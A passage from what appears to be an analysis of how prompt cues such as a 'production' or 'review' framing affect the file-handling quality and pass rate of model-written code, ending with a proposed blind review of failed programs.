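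Code written with the production cue has almost the same length, pass rate and number of warnings as the control code, but the share of files that might stay open is 12 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the control. This is good evidence that the cue improves how the model's code handles files, an improvement that isn't visible in the total number of warnings. But the result covers only one coding habit, so it doesn't show that the code is more careful in general.

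The results for the review cue are harder to interpret. Its programs have the fewest warnings per program and per line, and only 13 per cent of the files they open might stay open, but their pass rate is 12 points below the plain prompt's. Among passing programs, the share of files that might stay open is 18 per cent, too close to the plain prompt's 20 per cent to count as an improvement. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from failed programs, where the share is about 6 per cent if they open as many files as the passing ones.

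Those failed programs may close every file but check input too strictly, rejecting some that they must accept to pass the tests. Or they may be unfinished, with the file handling in place and the rest of the task missing. Either would produce the same figures. Restricting the comparison to commonly solved tasks wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it would exclude most of the failed programs. Someone would have to read a random sample of them, without knowing which prompt produced each one, and record whether each has extra checks or is missing steps.
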